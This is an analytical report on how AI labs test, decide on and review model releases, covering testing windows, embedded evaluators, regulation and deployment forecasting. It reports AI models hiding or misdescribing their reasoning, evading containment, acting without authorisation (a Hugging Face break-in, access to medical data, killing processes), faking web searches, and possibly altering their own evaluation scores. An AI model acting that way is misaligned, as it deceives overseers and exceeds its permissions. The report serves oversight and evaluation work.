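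| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Only GPT-5's testing period came close. METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release on August 7. But it delivered preliminary results on Friday, August 1, after about 16 business days, which left OpenAI three full working days to act on them before the release.

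These figures cover only cases where someone disclosed the duration, so they may not be typical. The labs' own teams also test for longer than outsiders do, and the code's benchmark is not specifically about outside access.

A short testing window limits which tests an evaluator can run, as well as how many times it can run them. An evaluator with a week can use tests it already has, but can't build a new one for a model that behaves in an unfamiliar way. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, less than two weeks before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic released the model on schedule, though the missing assessment was no evidence that the model was safe.

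*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and had squeezed its final safety tests into a week. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but that the launch had been stressful. Outside red-teamers had worked with earlier snapshots for about two and a half months, so the pressure fell mainly on the last round of tests, which used the version closest to the released product.

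Testing deadlines can do harm too. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy because staff were improving how they elicited the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval gives testers more time, but a model can also change more between rounds.

### Conflicts of interest inside a lab

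Labs mostly evaluate their own models. The team that trained a model wants it to ship, and even a separate test team works for the same chief executive. Anthropic relied mainly on 16 of its own employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour also gave more favourable results than the UK AI Security Institute's. A lab has less reason than an outsider to keep looking for situations in which its model fails, though the difference in results doesn't prove bias.

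Warnings can also come from people with no authority to act on them. SAG can advise the chief executive against a release, but it can't delay one by withholding its recommendation. OpenAI has since promised to let doubts like the GPT-4o testers' block a launch. But someone has to decide whether a doubt is serious enough, and that person may also be responsible for the launch.

Competition can lower the safeguards a lab requires. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in a given field without comparable safeguards, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements in that field. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

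The last condition alone wouldn't stop a gradual decline. If one lab blocks 80% of dangerous requests and the others block 99%, a second lab could drop to 90% and still be more protective than the first. A third lab could then justify dropping to 90% too. Each step may seem to add little risk because a less protected model is already available. The rule therefore depends heavily on the company making its own honest estimate of overall risk.

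A newer conflict arises when a model helps to run its own evaluations. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug its evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. If the model misunderstood a task, the same error could affect both its answer and its repair of the test. The model could also deliberately alter results to look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledged that risk, though it didn't think the model was doing this. A lab could reduce the risk by giving the repairs to an older model from another developer and having a person check every change that alters a score, but both measures would add work when time is already short.

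### What employees have said

Labs have formal channels for staff who think the rules are being broken. OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and SAG's recommendation. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches also bans retaliation. In early 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels are more useful to an employee who has seen the company break a rule than to one who thinks the rules are too weak.

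David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years, made the second kind of complaint in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without spending enough time on safety. He argued for the kind of rigour used at a nuclear plant, and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he repeated the criticism in an interview with NPR, saying the "culture is broken".

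Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as models become more capable. Trial and error works well when the problem is a flattering chatbot that the company can replace in a day, but badly once an agent has broken into someone else's computers. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

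Other safety staff had left before him. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, Miles Brundage that October, and Andrea Vallone a year later, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when Leike left, and disbanded what seems to have been its successor in February 2026. The company had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, but the team got about 1 to 2%, according to *The New Yorker*. People leave jobs for many reasons, so turnover alone doesn't show that a lab ignored their results. The shortage of computing power is more telling, because a team needs computing power to run large evaluations.

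Anthropic has faced similar criticism. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe their employers' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies spoke to Axios in November. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct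 knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

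The Axios account doesn't establish how many employees share these fears, and the published version contains no test results that an outsider could check. But both companies had halted training that year after their agents took unauthorised actions, so the models are clearly difficult to control. It is still unclear whether executives would release one of these models against their staff's advice, though OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is evidence that they don't always prioritise a launch.

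### What outside evaluators can change

In 2024, outside evaluators had little access to models before release. The blog AI Lab Watch noted that year that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, but the groups could test them only with safety training in place and could not fine-tune them. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability is stronger evidence when the evaluator has deeper access than ordinary users will have.

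Access has since improved. METR carried out two wider risk assessments in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. It recommends going beyond tests of a single model to examine whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and computing credit. It can embarrass a company or persuade its leaders with a critical assessment, but it can't stop a release, and it needs the company's cooperation to get internal access again.

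Government institutes depend on cooperation too. The UK institute published its troubling results on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's release. The results could still lead OpenAI to change the product or train the next model differently, but they came too late to affect the release decision. An institute with three working days before a launch could in principle warn the lab in time, but only about faults that are quick to find.

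Testing a finished model also misses harm that happens during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo therefore argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a lab with the same access as employees.

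In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's control of them during training, evaluations or internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work an essential part of the deal. Without that right, a company could present a narrow review as a general endorsement. Transluce will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Having an outside group review those tests addresses the problem of a lab evaluating itself.

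Critics say the arrangement falls short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and OpenAI for inviting them voluntarily, but reaches the same conclusion. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord that AI companies signed that autumn.

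Embedded evaluators may learn of a fault early enough for the lab to fix it, which gives them more practical influence than they would have by reporting after launch. But their role is still advisory. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little effect on actual decisions.

The reviewers that Anthropic's trust approves are in a similar position. Anthropic selects them, although the trust can reject any it considers too friendly to the company. They can only comment on the company's Risk Reports, and their review may come after a model's release because Anthropic publishes the reports on a regular schedule rather than for each launch. The trust has more leverage because it has a role in choosing directors, but that is a slow way to influence a decision about one model.

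### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turns some company promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

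OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet these duties and the European ones. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but doesn't approve models before release. A company can amend its framework if it publishes and justifies material changes within 30 days. The law can therefore make a lab follow its own rules, but does little to stop it from choosing weak ones.

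Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only outside check that could overrule a company's decision to offer a model, though only in the EU.

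The Act doesn't create a licensing system, however. Under the code of practice, a provider has to submit its safety report by the time the model goes on the market, so the Commission will usually begin its own examination after release. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. In its framework, the company commits to fixing breaches of the code that it finds, but says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The Commission can cite the benchmark of 20 business days when a provider has given its evaluators only three days.

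### Should a company decide alone?

Jasper Jackson of the publication Transformer thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but worried that the choice was the company's to make. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points to the financial reward for having the best model on the market. Some users had responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic, and the cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. Even if OpenAI resists such pressure, a competitor that is behind may not. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI can be relied on to report its own failures, because it seems to have waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

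The argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they know more about their models and can act faster. A lab's staff have watched the model throughout its training, can read every transcript and know which tests are faulty. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra without having to persuade anyone outside the company. A regulator with a few specialists would know less, and it might hold back useful models because it would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the benefits.

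The earlier example of a test with a 5% cut-off illustrates both arguments. The cut-off assumes that shipping a fault does 20 times as much harm as holding the model. If the company bears all the harm from a delay but only half the harm from a fault, its own cut-off is 10%. It would ship a candidate with a 5.5% chance of a serious fault, even though counting the harm to everyone would justify holding it. An outside body that counted all the harm would use the 5% cut-off. But if it couldn't see the lab's best test, it would still put the chance of a fault at 10% and hold a candidate even when that test had lowered the estimate to 2.3%.

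A lab knows more about its models than outsiders do partly because of the access it chooses to give them, so embedded evaluators could narrow the gap. The dispute is over who should be able to let a model go ahead, but the argument from speed mainly supports leaving companies free to stop one, which an outside decision-maker would not prevent.

One option is to require approval from both the lab and an outside body. If each independently stops 80% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, only 4% of faulty models get through, but the share of sound models held back rises to almost 10%. The gain would be much smaller if the outside body relied on the lab's tests, since both would then miss the same faults. The delays would be hard to justify for a small product update but easier to justify for a model near a threshold for catastrophic harm.

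An outside decision-maker would also need a standard to apply. AI Lab Watch thought in 2024 that labs were unlikely to accept a meaningful, binding outside test unless regulation required it, but knew of no existing test good enough to impose. Labs now have far more information than a regulator does and still struggle to rule out dangerous abilities, so a legal deadline wouldn't by itself produce a clear answer. The law would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

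OpenAI has argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. In late November 2026 it proposed shared limits, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond agreed levels of capability. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be set and how a lab would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but only if someone could check that every company was following them.

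Control over public release alone would also leave a large gap. According to Mills, some people think labs should keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. A company that did this could avoid an outside veto on release while its own staff and agents kept using the model. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so an outside body meant to prevent such incidents would also need a say in training and internal use.

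## Recording a decision and checking it afterwards

A lab can learn from a release decision only if it knows what it expected at the time. Memory is unreliable because people who have seen how a launch turned out tend to recall having been surer of that outcome than they were. A decision record is a dated document that sets out the choice, the evidence, a forecast and the results that would change the lab's mind. Writing down those results in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away.

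### Writing the record

The first four entries belong in the record before testing starts. The others follow once the results are in.

1. The choice and its alternatives. Besides releasing or holding a model, a lab can usually release it to fewer users, switch off a risky tool or test for another week.
2. The results that would change the choice, as numbers where possible.
3. The tests, with the version, harness and known faults of each, including the share of known failures it catches.
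4. The person who will decide.
5. The results with their margins of error, and the estimated chance of a serious fault.
6. Dissenting views in the dissenters' own words, even if they can't fully explain them.
7. The decision, the reasons for it and any departure from the second entry.
8. A forecast that the lab can check after launch, such as the number of serious incidents per 100,000 tasks.
9. The date or event that reopens the decision.

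A published template can help with the entries on tests and results. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a card that links each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The card has space for outside assessments, and they recommend publishing it with a clear way to challenge its claims. When they filled in a card for one of the Qwen3 models, six of the eleven capability scores had no stated metric and the safety section was empty. The card doesn't cover the decision the results led to, so a lab still needs the other entries.

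Corrections should go into the record as dated additions, so that readers can see what the lab believed when it decided. For example, OpenAI used a change log in its system card for GPT-6 Astra to record that on September 22, 2026, almost three weeks after launch, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration.

### An invented release

The lab, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. The lab sells an agent that processes companies' invoices, and it has a candidate that costs a third less to run. It can release the candidate to everyone, release it to 2% of customers for two weeks, or hold it back. A serious fault here means a tendency to pay or delete invoices without approval.

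Before testing, the lab writes down its conditions. It will hold the candidate if the tests can't rule out a fall in capability of more than 2 points, or if the chance of a serious fault is above 20%. It will release to everyone only if that chance is below 5%. The 5% and 20% cut-offs follow from the losses, as in the earlier rule for shipping or holding a model. Staff judge that a serious fault would be 20 times as bad as a delay if the model is released to everyone, but only five times as bad in a small release, where they can check and reverse payments.

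On the capability test, the current agent completes 355 of 500 tasks (71.0%) and the candidate completes 363 (72.6%). Their results differ on 50 tasks. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.4, so the lab can't claim an improvement. But the 90% interval excludes any fall larger than 0.7 points, so the candidate meets the condition on capability.

The candidate also passes a behaviour test, in which the agent must get approval before it pays or deletes anything. But the record notes that when staff tried this test on 20 earlier versions with known faults, it caught only eight. It also flags 5% of sound versions. If the chance of a serious fault was 10% before testing, a pass leaves

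(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6%.

Then one of the lab's six expert testers writes that the candidate "moves on too fast" after she replies. She can't produce a failure or say what bothers her. According to the lab's old records, testers gave unexplained warnings for half of the versions that proved faulty and a fifth of those that proved sound. Her warning therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, raising them from 0.07 to about 0.18, a 15% chance. This calculation treats the tester's judgement as independent of the behaviour test.

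The lab chooses the limited release. The table shows how the decision would have changed with different evidence or stakes.

| Situation | Chance of a serious fault | Limit for a small release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15% | 20% | Limited release |
| No warning | 6.6% | 20% | Limited release |
| No warning, and a behaviour test that catches 80% of faults | 2.3% | 20% | Full release |
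| Warnings four times as common for faulty versions as for sound ones | 22% | 20% | Hold |
| Payments are hard to reverse, so a fault costs ten times as much as a delay | 15% | 10% | Hold |
| The candidate fails the behaviour test | 69% | 20% | Hold |

Staff know the behaviour test's detection rate only roughly, because they tried it on 20 faulty versions. The true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 60%. That would put the chance of a fault between about 10% and 19%, which still supports a limited release.

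To make a forecast, the lab has the candidate model redo 50,000 past tasks in a simulation. A monitor flags 10 of them for serious misbehaviour, so the lab expects about 20 flags in the 100,000 tasks of the limited release. The head of product signs the record, which requires the lab to reopen the decision after two weeks, or at once if the monitor raises more than 40 flags or the lab can't recover a payment.

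The release produces 30 flags, 1.5 times the forecast. In 18 of them, the agent took a vague reply such as "looks fine" as approval to pay. The behaviour test contained no vague replies, which is probably what the tester had sensed. At the two-week review, the lab keeps the release at 2%, writes a test based on the 18 cases and retrains the candidate.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A lab can't tell from one release whether 15% was a good estimate, and at ten such decisions a year it would need many years to find out. Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave are easier to check, because a single launch produces thousands of conversations.

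In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After launch, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. OpenAI later used a version of this method to replay Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra.

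The team froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although the forecasts did use a software update made after the release. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective. To score a forecast, the team used

error = max(forecast rate / actual rate, actual rate / forecast rate),

so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 has an error of 1.5 if the actual number is 15. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

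The simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common than OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. With so few cases, two equally good methods would differ by that much at least 6% of the time.

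A simpler method, assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, did about as well overall. The table shows how often the simulation came closer than this method to GPT-5.4's actual rate.

| Simulation compared with | Categories where the simulation was closer |
|---|---|
| Estimates from difficult prompts | 6 of 9 |
| Assuming no change, all categories | 11 of 20 |
| Assuming no change, where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
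| Assuming no change, where it changed by less | 3 of 9 |

OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes, since those matter most for a launch. But a lab can't know beforehand which categories will change a lot, and a prediction of no change is bound to be inaccurate for those that do. The simulation is more useful as a warning that something may change than as a replacement for the previous model's rates.

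The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The simulated rates still didn't match the actual ones, so most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

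One advantage of the method is that models seldom recognise it as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests. But the method can't measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages.

The study has another limit that better software wouldn't remove. The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so if it misses some kind of deception, both numbers will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. A lab should also compare its forecasts with evidence that doesn't come from the grader, such as user complaints and a random sample of conversations that people have read.

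Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected to agents as for the others. The WildChat conversations are short and contain little agentic work, so an outside evaluator could use them to check a chatbot but not a coding agent.

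A lab can learn from a forecast only if it can still score it later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. It also discloses that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. To avoid this, a lab can keep a working copy of the software behind each forecast until it has the results.

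### Rerunning, adding and retiring tests

After an incident, a lab should run its old tests on the version that caused it. If that version passes, the tests catch a smaller share of faults than the lab thought. In the invented example, the behaviour test has now caught 8 of 21 faulty versions (38%) instead of 8 of 20 (40%).

A lab can check its monitors in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a trial on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as serious misbehaviour. The monitor classified each transcript ten times and rated it serious 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle an unforeseen kind. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half as serious. Staff mainly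 reviewed cases the monitor rated serious, so they might have missed most new kinds of serious misbehaviour.

Each incident should also lead to a new test, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Before relying on the test, the lab should confirm that the faulty version fails it and that a sound version passes. The lab should vary the test's details and keep some variations out of training.

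The test should score what the model tried to do, even if the attempt failed. When OpenAI replayed the failures of its long-running model, the cases it judged low severity included a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out, but it might work next time.

The collection of tests would keep growing if none were retired. A test is ready to retire when no plausible result would change a decision. OpenAI's main HealthBench test of medical conversations is close to that point. GPT-5 scored 57.7 on it and GPT-6 Astra 58.3, while scores on a newer version for clinicians rose from 46.2 to 64.7. OpenAI thinks scores on the older test are approaching the level at which noise hides further progress.

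Faulty grading is another reason to drop a test, at least until the lab fixes it. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI stopped using two tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour. One had unreliable answer grading, and in the other, the monitor and the grader checked for different things.

A test that every model passes can still be worth running as a low-effort check for regressions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on OpenAI's test of extremist content, but GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%. The drop may have been due to chance, since most of the declines in that set of tests were not statistically significant. But if OpenAI had retired the test after three perfect scores, it would not have known there was a drop to investigate.

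### Anthropic's review of its own compliance

Labs can also check whether they followed their own rules. In October 2024, a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a short review of the ways it had not fully followed the policy.

| Subject | What happened | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months and clarified its definition |
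| Tests of autonomous work | Staff replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which it could be read as requiring | Removed the ambiguity |
| Elicitation | Some tests did not let the model reason first or take the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| A sixfold safety buffer | The tests in one field were not designed to establish it | Relied on observations and rough predictions, and noted this in the new policy |

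Anthropic judged that every case posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

There is a good case for this response. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, in enough detail for others to criticise them. A strict deadline would have cut short the staff's work on better tests, and keeping a buffer that nobody could measure would have given false reassurance.

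But Anthropic, which had missed the requirements, also judged how much the lapses mattered and rewrote the rules. Doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. Replacing the buffer with rough predictions was more honest but left the original problem unsolved, and Anthropic expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

For the late evaluations, Anthropic needed only to log an exception with a new date, a reason and the name of whoever approved it. It could then have considered separately whether three months was too short for every future round. Anthropic also believed there was little risk that its tests had substantially understated the model's abilities. It could have checked this by rerunning the tests with the missing elicitation techniques and publishing both sets of scores.
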